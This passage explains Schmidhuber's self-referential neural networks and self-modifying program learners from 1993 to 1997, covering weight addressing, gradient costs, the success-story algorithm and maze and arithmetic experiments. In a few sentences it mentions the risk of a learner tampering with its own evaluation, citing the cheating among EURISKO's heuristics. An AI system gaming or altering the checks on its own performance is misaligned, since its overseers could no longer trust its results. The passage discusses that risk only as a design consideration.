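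The effect of a write depends on where the connection leads. In a simplified example, the connection from the eval unit to the delta unit has a weight of 0.1, and the delta unit passes on its input unchanged and receives nothing from other units for the moment. The ordinary input stays at 1, and the modifying units hold the address of the connection from that input to the output.

At step *t* the output is 0.5 and the correct answer is 1. At *t*+1 the eval unit carries the error, 0.5. At *t*+2 the delta unit puts out 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and at *t*+3 the weight from the input to the output is 0.05 higher. The change first improves the output at *t*+4. With the input at 1, this is the rule that adjusted a single weight in the earlier example, and the weight from eval to delta is its learning rate, η. A person had to choose η in that example, but this network can change it, because η has an address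 like any other weight. If the modifying units switch to that address while other connections drive delta to 0.5, the same operation that changed the input-to-output weight raises η from 0.1 to 0.6. The same error then produces a correction six times as large.

The equations do not ensure that such a change is an improvement. If the modifying units stay on the connection from eval to delta and the error remains at 0.5, increases in the weight make its later increases larger. It goes from 0.1 to 0.15, 0.2 and 0.275, and after eight writes it is about 1.3. A network can damage its learning this way in very few steps, and the damage may be hard to reverse if the weights needed to repair it have also changed.

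### More weights than units

The network uses addresses because it cannot have one output unit for each of its own weights. That arrangement, used in the simplest version of the 1991 design, works only when the weights belong to a different network. Adding 460 output units to the small network, one for each current weight, would give it 480 non-input units and (3 + 480) × 480 = 231,840 weights. Each new unit adds a connection from every existing unit, so there are always more weights than output units. Schmidhuber (1993), in *A Neural Network That Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels*, gives this as the reason self-reference needs a compact form of addressing.

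Binary addresses are one of many compact ways to refer to weights. In theory, a single unit could specify changes to all the weights at once, because a number with unlimited decimal places can hold any amount of information. Schmidhuber mentions this but points out that no practical system has unlimited precision.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, later generalized the counting argument. A layer whose *N* units all connect to one another has *N*² weights but only *N* activities. For the activities to determine changes to all the weights, each activity must help determine the changes to several weights. In the network with 460 weights, the nine modifying units and the delta unit supply only ten numbers, all of which enter into the equation for every weight.

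Ten numbers cannot specify 460 independent changes, and in practice the network can make one deliberate change per step. It therefore needs at least 460 steps to adjust every weight once. With 1,000 hidden units, it would need more than a million. An ordinary learning algorithm usually adjusts all the weights after each example or batch of examples, so a network that imitated one by changing a single weight at a time would be very slow. Schmidhuber noted that it would be straightforward to let the network change several weights in parallel. The multiplication from 1991 makes this possible, and later self-referential networks adopted it.

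Brains probably do not address their synapses individually. Schmidhuber estimated that his own brain had 10¹⁵ synapses, so 50 bits would be enough to address each one, but he knew of no biological evidence that a brain can do this for even a single synapse. He thought people might change their synapses indirectly, by associating one pattern of activity with another. He did not consider this a fundamental difference from the artificial network, which has no concept of a weight either. It only receives numbers through val and outputs numbers through delta.

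### What the network can compute in principle

Schmidhuber claimed that the network could in principle run any computable procedure for changing its weights, within the limits of its size and running time. The argument starts with a recurrent network whose weights stay constant. A digital computer works by repeatedly applying Boolean functions, which take zeros and ones as inputs and produce zeros and ones as outputs. Simple units can compute these functions too. For example, a unit that adds 1.5 to two inputs weighted −1 each, and is active whenever the sum is above zero, is active unless both inputs are 1. This unit is a NAND gate, and a computer's whole processor can be built from such gates. A recurrent network with enough hidden units to serve as gates and memory can therefore, given enough steps, carry out any computation that a given computer with limited storage completes in a given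 number of cycles.

The computation may need many steps, but the input normally changes at every step, so Schmidhuber divided time into blocks and held the input constant throughout each one. A block of 1,000 steps gives the network that many steps to calculate and change weights before the next input arrives. The network can compute for longer if the blocks are lengthened and store more if hidden units are added. Adding hidden units also adds connections, but the number of address units grows much more slowly than the number of connections, as the figures for 100 and 1,000 hidden units show.

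At each step, the network takes in its ordinary inputs, the errors from eval, the weight just read through val, and its previous outputs and addresses. It computes its next outputs, the addresses for reading and writing, and delta. A procedure for changing weights needs only these inputs and outputs, since it uses errors and current weights to determine which weight to change and by how much. A large enough network can therefore run such a procedure. The weights encode the procedure, and they all have addresses, so the procedure can also change itself. After such a change, the network may have a different way of making changes, and it can change that too. In this sense, a single network contains the whole hierarchy of meta-levels.

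The argument has some gaps. Boolean functions use only zeros and ones, but val and delta need to take other values. Schmidhuber writes that extending the result to real numbers is "not difficult" with suitable activation functions, but he does not give the proof. A more serious problem is that the first step assumes constant weights. A procedure that rewrites itself one weight at a time passes through many intermediate versions, some of which may be unable to complete the rewrite. One solution is to build the new circuit from unused connections and then switch to it with a few final changes. This would require spare units and considerable organization, but it does not seem to contradict the claim.

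The claim is also weaker than some results about recurrent networks. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023) write in *Practical Computational Power of Linear Transformers and Their Recurrent and Self-Referential Extensions* that recurrent networks can carry out any computation given infinite precision and unlimited steps, but that this has limited practical significance. Recent studies usually assume finite precision and allow only as many steps as there are inputs. The 1993 argument falls between these, assuming a finite network but allowing as many steps per input as the designer chooses. The 460-weight network, with no hidden units, could run only very simple procedures.

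Kirsch and Schmidhuber show that for any self-referential network, there is an ordinary recurrent network with fixed weights that produces the same outputs from the same inputs. The ordinary network keeps the self-referential network's weights in its activity and updates them there, so it too can learn while it runs and improve how it learns. Kirsch and Schmidhuber conclude that self-reference has no fundamental advantage in what a network can represent as long as a human-designed procedure optimizes the starting values. The 1993 network relied on such a procedure.

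But the ordinary network may have to be much bigger. To store 460 changing weights in its activity, one per unit, it needs at least 460 units, and therefore at least 211,600 weights if the units are all connected to one another. The self-referential network stores the same information in the weights it already has, much as the 1991 design stored the position of a car. Its advantage is therefore its smaller size, not greater generality. Self-reference would matter more in a system without an outside optimizer, because any value the system could not change would stay at its initial setting.

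Schmidhuber (1993), in *An 'Introspective' Network That Can Learn to Run Its Own Weight Change Algorithm*, calls the design the first neural network with "explicit potential control over all adaptive parameters governing its behavior". The adaptive parameters are the weights. The network can change all of them, but not the number of units, their activation functions, the addresses, the function *g* or the equations for reading and writing. It also cannot change how eval is calculated. It can ignore its errors by setting the weights from eval to zero, but it can reduce the reported errors only by giving better answers. This protects it from the kind of cheating that arose among EURISKO's heuristics.

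The preference for weights that lead to better evaluations also stays fixed. Schmidhuber calls this top-level rule the "basic rule of the game" in *A Neural Network That Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels*. The generality argument shows only that suitable weights exist for a large enough network. The network starts with random weights, which almost certainly encode no useful way of learning, so something outside the network has to find better ones.

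## Training the 1993 network, and what its papers showed

In all three 1993 papers, Schmidhuber uses gradient descent to find good starting weights. During a sequence of inputs, only the network itself changes its weights, through its delta and modifying units. After the sequence, gradient descent slightly adjusts the weights the network started with. The next sequence begins from these adjusted weights, and the changes the network made during the previous sequence are discarded.

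### What gradient descent minimizes

The error at one step, and the total error over a sequence, are:

*E*(*t*) = ½ Σₖ evalₖ(*t*+1)²

*E*total = *E*(1) + *E*(2) + … + *E*(last step)

The eval units carry each error one step late, which is why the first formula contains *t*+1. After each sequence, gradient descent changes every starting weight *s* in proportion to the slope of the total error, with a fixed learning rate α:

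new *s* = *s* − α · ∂*E*total/∂*s*

Every step counts towards the total, so a network that learns quickly during the sequence scores better than one that reaches the same result slowly. Suppose the input is always 1, and the correct answer is 3 in half of the sequences and 1 in the other half. If the weight from input to output never changes, its best value is 2. The output is then off by 1 at every step, and the total error over 100 steps is 50. A network that starts at 2 and removes 10 per cent of the remaining error at each step has a total of only about 2.6, and one that removes 20 per cent has about 1.4. (These figures ignore the few steps that pass between an error and its correction.)

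If the correct answer were 3 in every sequence, gradient descent could set the starting weight to 3, and the network would have nothing to learn while it ran. Whether training encourages the network to learn how to learn therefore depends on the choice of sequences. Schmidhuber suggested joining many ordinary training sequences into one long one, which would in theory help the network find regularities among the solutions to different tasks.

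### Carrying the derivatives forward

In an ordinary recurrent network, a small change to a weight affects later steps only through the activities of the units. In the self-referential network, it can also affect later weights, including those that determine further weight changes. Gradient descent therefore has to keep track of two families of derivatives. For a starting weight *s*, a unit *u* and a connection with weight *w*ᵢⱼ, they are:

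*p*(*u*, *t*) = ∂*u*(*t*)/∂*s*

*q*(*w*ᵢⱼ, *t*) = ∂*w*ᵢⱼ(*t*)/∂*s*

*p* is the rate at which a unit's activity at step *t* changes with *s*, and *q* is the rate at which a connection's current weight changes with *s*. At step 1, every *p* is 0, and every *q* is 0 except that of the connection *s* belongs to, which is 1. In an ordinary recurrent network, the *q* values would not change during the sequence.

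The computer obtains the derivatives for each step from those of the step before. For an ordinary input, *p* is always 0, because the environment sets the input. For an eval unit, *p*(eval, *t*+1) = −*p*(*o*, *t*), since a higher output means a lower difference from the correct answer. Where there is no correct answer, it is 0. A non-input unit *k* depends on the activities of the units that feed it and on the weights of the connections between them, so both families enter:

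*p*(*y*ₖ, *t*+1) = *f*′ · Σₗ ( *w*ₖₗ(*t*) · *p*(*u*ₗ, *t*) + *u*ₗ(*t*) · *q*(*w*ₖₗ, *t*) )

The slope *f*′ is that of the unit's activation function. For the weights, the rule follows from the write equation:

*q*(*w*ᵢⱼ, *t*+1) = *q*(*w*ᵢⱼ, *t*) + *p*(Δ, *t*) · *g* + 2Δ(*t*) · *g*′ · Σₘ (modₘ(*t*) − adrₘ) · *p*(modₘ, *t*)

Here *g* and its slope *g*′ are evaluated at the squared distance between the modifying units and the connection's address, and adrₘ is bit *m* of that address. The second and third terms cover the effect of *s* on the size of the write and on where it goes, respectively. The rule for the val unit has the same form, with the analysing units in place of the modifying units and a sum over all the connections.

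The example with correct answers of 3 and 1 illustrates these rules. The weight from input to output starts at 2, and the weight from eval to delta starts at *s*, which is 0.1 here. As before, the delta unit passes on its input unchanged, and the modifying units hold the address of the input-to-output connection. The table shows how the first error passes through the network.

| Step | Quantity | Value if the answer is 3 | Derivative | Value if the answer is 1 | Derivative |
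|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *t* | Output | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| *t*+1 | Eval | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| *t*+2 | Delta | 0.1 | 1 | −0.1 | −1 |
| *t*+3 | Input-to-output weight | 2.1 | 1 | 1.9 | −1 |
| *t*+4 | Output | 2.1 | 1 | 1.9 | −1 |

Each output adds −eval · *p*(*o*) to the slope of the total error, using the eval value that arrives one step later. At *t*+4 the error is 0.9 in the first case and −0.9 in the second, so the contribution for the eval-to-delta weight is −0.9 both times. Whichever answer is correct, gradient descent therefore raises this weight, which serves as the network's own learning rate, and the network learns faster. The same calculation for the starting value of the input-to-output weight gives −0.81 in one case and +0.81 in the other. These cancel, so that weight stays at 2, halfway between the two answers.

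An exact calculation requires smooth functions, as well as inputs and correct answers that do not depend on the network's earlier outputs. The calculation therefore cannot be exact for a robot whose movements determine what it sees next.

### The cost of exact gradients

The network with 460 weights has 460 × 460 = 211,600 weight derivatives and 23 × 460 = 10,580 activity derivatives. Each weight derivative requires a sum over nine address bits, so one step takes about 1.9 million operations, ignoring constant factors. For *n* weights, storage grows as *n*² and the time per step as *n*² log *n*. A network with a million weights would have a trillion weight derivatives, which would fill four terabytes at four bytes each. With 20-bit addresses, each step would take about 20 trillion operations.

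These figures come from the derivation, which is the same in all three papers. The abstract of *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* and the introduction to *An 'Introspective' Network That Can Learn to Run Its Own Weight Change Algorithm* instead give the time per step as order *n* log *n*. Schmidhuber seems to have left out the square. Just running the network takes time of order *n* log *n*, because every read or write compares an address with those of all *n* connections.

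Training an ordinary recurrent network also took a lot of computation. Real-time recurrent learning, a standard method, carries derivatives forward in the same way. According to Schmidhuber (1992), it takes time proportional to the fourth power of the number of non-input units, or roughly the square of the number of weights. With about 1,000 units and a million weights, it needs a trillion operations per step, compared with 20 trillion for the self-referential network. The difference in storage is greater, because the ordinary network needs only the derivatives of its activities, about a billion in this case.

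The 1992 article also describes a way to compute the same gradient for an ordinary network in time proportional to the cube of the number of units, or about a billion operations per step here. Schmidhuber thought similar speed-ups were possible for the self-referential network but did not work them out.

Another option is to trace the errors backwards from the end of the sequence. This takes time of order *n* log *n* per step, but the computer has to record the activities at every step, though it can recover the earlier weights by undoing the writes one at a time. For the small network, the record grows by 23 numbers per step and exceeds the 211,600 weight derivatives only after 9,200 steps. The forward method wastes a great deal of computation on short sequences, but its storage does not depend on the length of the sequence, which matters if many tasks are joined into one.

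### Why training could get stuck

Schmidhuber expected the total error to have many local minima, which are sets of starting weights that no small change improves, although much better sets exist elsewhere. He attributed this to the complexity of the network's dynamics without going into detail, but the addresses suggest a more specific reason.

Modifying units with small random weights and activities between 0 and 1 start out near 0.5. With the narrow *g* used earlier, every address is then too far away for a write to have a noticeable effect. The slope of *g* is also almost zero, which gives gradient descent almost no information about which way to move the addresses. Such an untrained network behaves like an ordinary recurrent network with fixed weights, and gradient descent will at first train it as one. If gradient descent finds a passable solution with fixed weights, the network may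 never learn to use its ability to change them.

Training can also run into trouble after a network has learned to write. Suppose it writes to connection 300 but would do better to write to connection 301, whose address differs in one bit. To change that bit, the output of one modifying unit has to pass through 0.5, where each of the two weights receives only 8 per cent of the intended change. If the writes to connection 300 were of some use, the error will usually rise before it falls, and gradient descent only makes changes that reduce the error locally. Success with one address is also little guide to its neighbours, because the numbering is arbitrary and connections 300 and 301 may have entirely different functions.

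A wider *g* would give gradient descent more useful gradients. With *g*(*z*) = exp(−*z*), a connection one bit away from the intended one receives 37 per cent of the change. But each write then also changes hundreds of other weights, and these unintended changes can add up to nearly 16 times the intended one. A designer would have to choose between precise writes and useful gradients, or perhaps begin with a wide *g* and narrow it during training.

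*A Neural Network That Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels* mentions another remedy, a variant with a biologically more plausible way of changing weights, which Schmidhuber describes as needing less computation to train and "less plagued" by local minima. He presented this work in *Reducing the ratio between learning complexity and number of time-varying variables* (Schmidhuber, 1993), at the same Amsterdam conference as the self-referential weight matrix. The ratio in the title is the computation needed for training divided by how many numbers a network can change while it runs. Real-time recurrent learning needs a trillion operations per step for 1,000 changing activities, or a billion for each. The self-referential network with a million weights needs 20 trillion for a million changing weights, or 20 million for each. By this measure, changing weights are a form of memory that takes fairly little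 computation to train, even though training the whole network takes more.

### What the network could not change

*A Neural Network That Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels* begins its derivation with a paragraph titled "Hardwired aspects of the learning algorithm". Schmidhuber asks why a paper inspired by the learning of learning algorithms should need such a paragraph, and answers that "there is no way of making everything adaptive". His example of a hardwired aspect is the preference for weights that lead to better evaluations.

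Training adds several fixed elements to those built into the network. People choose the formula for the total error, which gives every step equal weight, and they decide where each sequence begins and ends. They also choose gradient descent as the search method and set its learning rate, α.

Schmidhuber did not think this defeated the purpose. His claim to full self-reference was about the weights, all of which the network can change. It may change them in a way quite unlike gradient descent, "possibly by doing something smarter than that", but training favours such behaviour only if it lowers the total error. He therefore described the system as a self-referential "augmentation" of conventional recurrent networks. On this view, the fixed rule determines the goal but not how the network reaches it, which is a reasonable division.

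However, the danger that a learner will tamper with its own test justifies fixing only the standard of success, not the search method, and gradient descent is a search method. Keeping gradient descent fixed also fits poorly with Schmidhuber's own definition of self-reference. In a footnote, he refuses to call earlier pairs of networks self-referential because some of their weights could change only through conventional gradient descent. The same is true of the starting weights in the 1993 network. The network can change any weight during a sequence, but only gradient descent can change the value from which that weight begins the next one. The design therefore meets his definition only within a sequence.

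Improvements the network makes to its own learning during one sequence do not carry over to the next. If it finds a way to learn twice as fast halfway through a sequence, it starts the next one without that discovery. Gradient descent may shift the starting weights so that the network makes the discovery sooner, but its procedure and rate α stay the same however good the network becomes at learning.

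Schmidhuber called the reliance on fixed sequences "a major criticism" of the algorithm, and wrote that the final weight matrix is "essentially thrown away". He suggested testing the final weights against the best set so far after each sequence and keeping whichever does better, which he noted would amount to letting the network change its starting weights too. He added that performance could then only improve, which is true if the comparison is reliable. If the final weights happen to be tested on an easy sequence, a worse set may replace a better one. The final weights may also suit only the last task in the sequence, in which case the comparison has to include the earlier tasks again.

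He wanted a system that needed no prepared training sequences and learned to divide a single continuous stream of input into useful sequences itself. He left this system to future research.

### Whether anyone trained one

None of the three papers reports an experiment. In the introduction to *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix*, Schmidhuber calls the work a "thought experiment" meant to show a theoretical possibility. *A Neural Network That Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels* says that the network "must still learn to use" its mechanism for changing weights, and that experiments would have to show how practical the approach was. *An 'Introspective' Network That Can Learn to Run Its Own Weight Change Algorithm* also leaves the experimental evaluation of self-referential architectures for the future.

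The papers show that a computer can calculate exact gradients for such a network with a fixed amount of storage, but not that gradient descent ever finds weights with which the network improves its own learning. The worked example above makes finding such weights look easier than it is, because it starts with the modifying units already at the right address and a working connection from eval to delta, both of which a real network would have to learn.

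Schmidhuber described an earlier version of the design, before the gradient method, in *Steps Towards "Self-Referential" Learning*, a technical report he wrote at the University of Colorado in November 1992. In his 1993 papers, he describes the report's algorithm as a form of reinforcement learning that is "more general but less informed and less complex". Reinforcement learning works without correct answers, but a reward gives much less guidance than a gradient about which of several hundred weights to change. He mentions no results from the report when he cites it.

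It seems likely that nobody successfully trained a self-referential weight matrix at the time, though an unpublished attempt is quite possible. Later accounts also support this conclusion. In *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*, Schmidhuber grouped the 1992 report with two of the 1993 papers as work on a network "with the potential" to run its own weight change algorithm. In slides from 2016, he wrote that the 1993 networks "can learn" to do this, then contrasted them with a network that the computer scientist Sepp Hochreiter actually taught to learn a learning algorithm in 2001. Irie and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, observed in 2022 that researchers had proposed such architectures since the 1990s but had carried out few if any practical studies. None of these accounts attributes a training run to the 1992 report or to *Netzwerkarchitekturen, Zielfunktionen und Kettenregel*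 (Schmidhuber, 1993), the 216-page habilitation thesis in German that qualified him for a professorship.

Limited computing power alone does not explain the absence of results. At 10 million operations a second, 1,000 sequences of 100 steps with the 460-weight network would have taken about five hours, so a small trial was feasible, though a large network was not. Schmidhuber expected many local minima, which may have made a trial unattractive.

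A recent amateur version, the online project cybertronai's *self-referential-weight-matrix*, gives some idea of how hard such a network is to train. It trains a network with six hidden units to recognize which of four logical functions, such as AND or XOR, it is facing. The network sees all four possible inputs with their correct answers, then gives the answers itself. After about five seconds of training on a laptop, it gets 99.6 per cent of them right. But the project's author altered the design to make it trainable. Only one part of the weights changes during a sequence, and this part returns to zero before the next. The network cannot change the weights that decide where and how much to write, so by Schmidhuber's definition it is not self-referential. The project's author expects the version with a single matrix to be "much harder to optimize" and has not tried it. The project's description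 also wrongly credits the 1993 paper with a small sequence-learning experiment.

### Gradient descent as the top-level rule

By November 1994 Schmidhuber had changed his mind about the training method. In *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*, he called gradient descent "unsatisfactory" for assigning credit at the top level, partly because of local minima and partly because it needs repeatable training sequences. Gradient descent works out how the network should have started a sequence that is already over, which helps only if similar sequences follow and someone can return the network to its starting point each time. A learner acting in the world usually can't start over, because its earlier actions have changed the situation it faces.

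Schmidhuber also objected that gradient descent generally cannot take the whole history of learning into account. The total error covers what happens within a sequence, but not how many sequences the training has used. Two training runs that reach equally good starting weights therefore count as equal, even if one took 100 sequences and the other 100,000. This matters because reducing training time is a large part of what a system meant to improve its own learning needs to do.

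The rule Schmidhuber proposed instead counts all the time since the system was switched on, including time spent learning and evaluating changes. It drops gradient descent and the division into training sequences. It is still a fixed rule, however, and he labelled it "unmodifiable" in the report.

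## 1994 to 1997: self-modifying programs that were run

In his November 1994 report, Schmidhuber called the new method incremental self-improvement. He meant it to supply the credit rule that the 1987 thesis had lacked, and it used programs again instead of neural networks. The two experiments in the revised report are the first in this line of work in which a self-referential learner clearly learned something.

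### Programs drawn from probabilities

The learner has about 90 program cells. In the first experiment, each cell holds a probability for each number from 0 to 18, and each number stands for an instruction. The computer draws a number using the first cell's probabilities and reads it as an instruction. If the instruction needs arguments, the computer draws them from the cells that follow. It then executes the instruction and moves on to the next cell, unless the instruction was a jump. If the combination breaks the rules of the language, the computer returns to the first cell.

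All the probabilities start at 1/19, so the behaviour is completely random at first. Learning makes it more regular. Once the right number has a probability of 0.98 in each of three neighbouring cells, the learner carries out the same three-cell instruction about 94 per cent of the time.

Most of the instructions are ordinary ones for adding, comparing, copying and jumping. They operate on separate work cells, which serve as memory and are never reset during the learner's life. Apart from storage limits, the language is universal.

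Four more instructions deal with the probabilities. GetP copies a probability into a work cell, where the program can inspect it. IncP raises the probability of one number in one cell and lowers the others so that the total stays 1, and DecP does the opposite. If all 19 numbers start with a probability of 1/19 (0.053), an IncP that moves one of them halfway to 1 raises it to 0.526 and lowers each of the other 18 to 0.026. IncP has a number too, so a program can use IncP to make IncP itself more likely in any cell. No probability may fall below 0.001, so every instruction always remains possible.

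The fourth instruction, EndSelfMod, marks the end of a sequence of changes. A sequence begins with the first IncP or DecP after the previous EndSelfMod, and the top-level rule does not evaluate it until it has ended. Schmidhuber gave two reasons for the delay: reward may arrive long after the change that made it possible, and two changes may help together although each would do harm alone. A learner cannot postpone evaluation forever, because EndSelfMod also keeps a probability of at least 0.001. The time spent waiting still counts, so it lowers the learner's reward per step.

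### Undoing changes that do not pay

Before each change to a cell, the computer saves the cell's old probabilities, the time and the total reward so far. It keeps these records on a stack, a pile that grows and shrinks only at the top. Suppose that three sequences of changes, A, B and C, began at times *t*A, *t*B and *t*C, and that *R*(*t*) is the total reward up to time *t*. The top-level rule keeps all three as long as

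*R*(*t*)/*t* < (*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*A))/(*t* − *t*A) < (*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*B))/(*t* − *t*B) < (*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*C))/(*t* − *t*C)

The four fractions are the learner's average reward per step over its whole life, since A, since B and since C. If the average since C is not greater than the average since B, the computer takes C off the stack and restores the old probabilities. It then compares the averages since B and since A in the same way, and so on down the stack.

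Suppose A begins at step 100, when the total reward is 10; B at step 200, when it is 30; and C at step 300, when it is 60. The real rule runs after every instruction except during a sequence of changes, but this example applies it only at the three times in the table.

| Step | Total reward | Whole life | Since A | Since B | Since C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 | 0.250 | 0.300 | 0.350 | 0.400 | All three stay |
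| 500 | 115 | 0.230 | 0.263 | 0.283 | 0.275 | Computer undoes C |
| 700 | 130 | 0.186 | 0.200 | 0.200 | – | Computer undoes B |

At step 500, reward has slowed, and the rate since C is lower than the rate since B. C is therefore removed, while B and A still pass. By step 700, the rate since B is no longer higher than the rate since A, so B is removed too. A stays because the rate since A, 0.200, is still higher than the average over the whole life.

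The rate since B is an average of the rate between B and C and the rate since C, so C passes exactly when reward has come in faster since C than it did between B and C. The learner earned 30 in the 100 steps between B and C, a rate of 0.3, and the rate since C was lower, so C failed. A is much safer because the rate since A only has to exceed 0.1, the rate over the first 100 steps.

Change A gets credit for everything that happens after it, including reward that changes B and C made possible. An early change that leads to better later changes therefore has a lasting advantage, which it would not have under the bucket brigade.

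But A would get the same credit even if it had contributed nothing. Schmidhuber acknowledged that there is never proof that a change caused the reward that followed, and that the learner generalizes from a single experience. A useless or harmful change can survive because later changes more than make up for it. The computer cannot remove it without also removing everything above it, although the learner may compensate with new changes. The rule also restores only probabilities, not the contents of the work cells or the state of the outside world.

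### Writing 30 variables

The first task involves 30 variables, numbered 0 to 29. Every 1,000 steps, the learner receives one point for each variable whose value equals its own number, and then all the variables go back to 0. Variable 0 therefore earns a point if left unchanged. To earn more, the learner has to use Write, one of 19 instructions, with two arguments that refer to the same number.

Schmidhuber ran the learner for a billion steps, or a million payoffs. A control run of the same length, in which IncP and DecP had no effect, averaged 1.41 points per payoff, mostly from variable 0, with no trend. The table shows the self-modifying learner's progress.

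| Steps (millions) | Average payoff (maximum 30) | Surviving sequences of changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 40 |
| 400 | 19.3 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 23.7 | 132 |

Over its lifetime, the system earned about 18.7 million points, compared with 1.41 million for the control. It first got all 30 variables right after 286,918 payoffs, but could not do so reliably, partly because the minimum probabilities kept its behaviour somewhat random.

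At about step 109 million, the learner first got 21 variables right. It took almost another 100 million steps to beat this record. It then reached 23, 24, 25 and 26 within 18 million steps.

### The maze

The second task is a maze of 9 by 6 fields that the computer scientist Richard Sutton had used in 1991. The learner gets a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and then returns to the start. It senses whether each of the four neighbouring fields is blocked, but not where it is, and several places look the same. The shortest route takes 14 moves.

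With self-modification off, the learner needed 12,637 steps on average to reach the goal. With it on, the average had fallen to 79.7 by the end of a billion steps, including the time the computer spent on the top-level rule. The control's best trial in its entire life took 168 steps, more than twice as long as the other learner's average. (The total reward printed for the control would imply an average of only about 1,270 steps. This is probably a slip in the exponent, since the report elsewhere repeats that the average was over 12,000.)

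Here too, improvements came in bursts. After 2.75 million steps of learning, the fastest trial so far had taken 83 steps. That record stood for 5.3 million steps, then fell six times between steps 8.0 and 10.5 million, reaching 32, and was down to 22 by the end.

Schmidhuber also ran the maze with corrupted, unreliable inputs. The record reached 51 after 383 million steps and improved by only one step over the next 533 million. The learner then broke it 13 times within about 100 million steps, lowering it to 20. When the run ended at 1.5 billion steps, the record was 18.

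Schmidhuber compared the bursts to the history of science, in which a "revolutionary" discovery makes a series of smaller ones possible. During the burst in the corrupted run, the number of surviving sequences rose from 96 to 137, so the learner was changing. However, he did not identify the discovery behind any burst. A record is also a poor measure of skill, since it depends on the luckiest of many trials.

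The corrupted run is also puzzling because its record after about a billion steps was 20, slightly better than the 22 of the learner with reliable inputs. Perhaps neither learner relied much on its inputs, and both mainly learned a sequence of moves that usually led to the goal. It is hard to tell, because Schmidhuber gives no average trial length and no control for the corrupted run.

### Did the learner learn to learn?

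Both tasks are toy problems, and Schmidhuber seems to have run each condition only once. He wrote that the experiments were "not designed to impress" and that he was not attempting a statistical evaluation. Still, the learner clearly learned, because the differences from the controls are so large that chance is an unlikely explanation.

The controls do not show whether the learner also improved its way of learning, because switching off IncP and DecP removes all learning, not just learning about learning. A better control, which Schmidhuber did not report, would let the learner change the probabilities of ordinary instructions but hold those of IncP, DecP and EndSelfMod at their starting values. If the full learner did better than this control, self-reference would be the likely reason.

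Schmidhuber's evidence comes from the stack, which held 167 surviving changes at one point in the first experiment. Five had altered the probability of IncP in cell 14, and eight had altered the probability of EndSelfMod in various cells. He suggested that such changes could be interpreted as "learning how to learn".

The eight changes for EndSelfMod are about what chance would produce, since 167 changes spread evenly over the 19 possible numbers would give each number about nine. The five changes to IncP in a single cell look less accidental, but the surviving changes in general were concentrated in a few cells.

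Schmidhuber also does not say whether the changes made IncP more or less likely. The learner made 36,729 probability changes in its first million steps but only about 4,000 per million by step 10 million. Some of the surviving changes may simply have turned off self-modification where it wasted time, which is useful but closer to learning when to stop than to learning better.

The learner's self-improvement did not accelerate. Forty sequences of changes survived from the first 10 million steps, and the next 390 million added only 50, although the learner made about two million individual changes in that time. If it had become much better at improving itself, one might expect useful changes to become more frequent. But improvements become harder to find as performance rises, so these figures do not rule out better learning.

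### The success-story algorithm

Schmidhuber continued the work at IDSIA, a research institute in Lugano, Switzerland. He and his colleagues first called the top-level rule environment-independent reinforcement acceleration, and later the success-story algorithm. They now treated it as a separate component that could supervise any learning algorithm, which made a better experimental control possible.

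*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) combines the success-story algorithm with Levin search. This method, published by Leonid Levin in 1973, gives each program running time in proportion to its probability and starts again with twice as much time if none succeeds. The adaptive version raises the probabilities of the instructions in every successful program, so that similar programs come up sooner on the next task. Schmidhuber had tried something like this in September 1994, with good results, but was dissatisfied because nothing ensured that the adjustments would help.

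The test was a maze of 23 by 23 fields with seven goals, each further from the start than the last. The learner first had to find four goals, ten times, then five, six and seven. The researchers compared learners with and without the success-story algorithm. In one version they reset the probabilities whenever they added a goal, and in the other they did not.

| Total steps | Without undoing changes | With the success-story algorithm |
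|---|---|---|
| Probabilities reset at each new goal | 1.67 million | 1.05 million |
| Probabilities carried over | 1.82 million | 0.87 million |

Carrying over what the learner had learned made it faster with the success-story algorithm and slower without it. The algorithm kept 63 of the 996 changes that the ordinary learner accumulated in the second version. Levin search without learning needed 39.4 million steps to find each set of goals once.

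Schmidhuber and colleagues describe a learner that had found the fifth goal and whose probabilities then strongly favoured the shortest program for reaching it. That program ended with an instruction to go forward until blocked and turn right, but the sixth goal needed a jump at that point. While the learner searched without success, its reward per step fell, and the algorithm undid some of the recent changes to the probabilities. This made jumps more likely again, and the learner found the sixth goal sooner.

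This is the strongest evidence in these papers that the top-level rule is useful, though it has weaknesses. The researchers tried 95 learning rates for each method and reported only the best. They added random noise to the rate only with the success-story algorithm, where it helped, and they do not say how many runs the figures represent. But the algorithm made the choice of learning rate much less critical, since all the tasks were solved in acceptable time at every rate with it, while many rates failed without it.

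But the learner in this experiment was not self-referential, because a person had written the formula that adjusted the probabilities and the learner could not change it. The experiment therefore tests only the value of undoing changes, not self-modification.

### Functions, keys and doors

The 1997 paper again implements self-modification with programs that change their own probabilities. In one experiment, the learner had to compute a series of functions that became gradually harder as it improved, starting with *x* + *y* and ending with (*x* + *y* − *z*)⁸. It received a reward only if its answer was correct to within 0.0001.

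After about 100 million trials, the learner could compute the last function almost perfectly. Its most likely program performed two subtractions, squared the result three times and jumped back to the start. Random search would have needed about 10¹⁷ trials, a billion times as many. But it would have started with the hardest function, while the learner could build on easier ones, which would help almost any learner. About 200 of the learner's 500,000 changes survived.

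The researchers also plotted how often the learner used its instruction for raising probabilities. The frequency rose sharply soon after the start and fell towards the end, when there was little left to learn. They presented this as a rough sign that the learner was learning when to modify itself, but admitted that it was "quite difficult" to find out how far this went. Learning the task was enough to explain the fall, because by the end most of the cells in use gave a probability of about 0.99 to the right arithmetic instruction or argument, which left almost no probability for self-modification. The early rise is harder to explain in this way.

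The most complex task, from a 1996 report, involved two learners in an environment of 600 by 500 pixels. One had to find a key and open a door for the other, which then had to find a second key and open a second door. Either could then go to the goal. The learner that reached it received 5 points and the other 3. At first they reached the goal only about once every 300,000 instruction cycles. After a billion cycles, the average time had fallen by a factor of 60, averaged over four simulations. Several versions of Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, could not solve the task. The designers had given the learners some help, including instructions for turning towards a key, a door or the goal.

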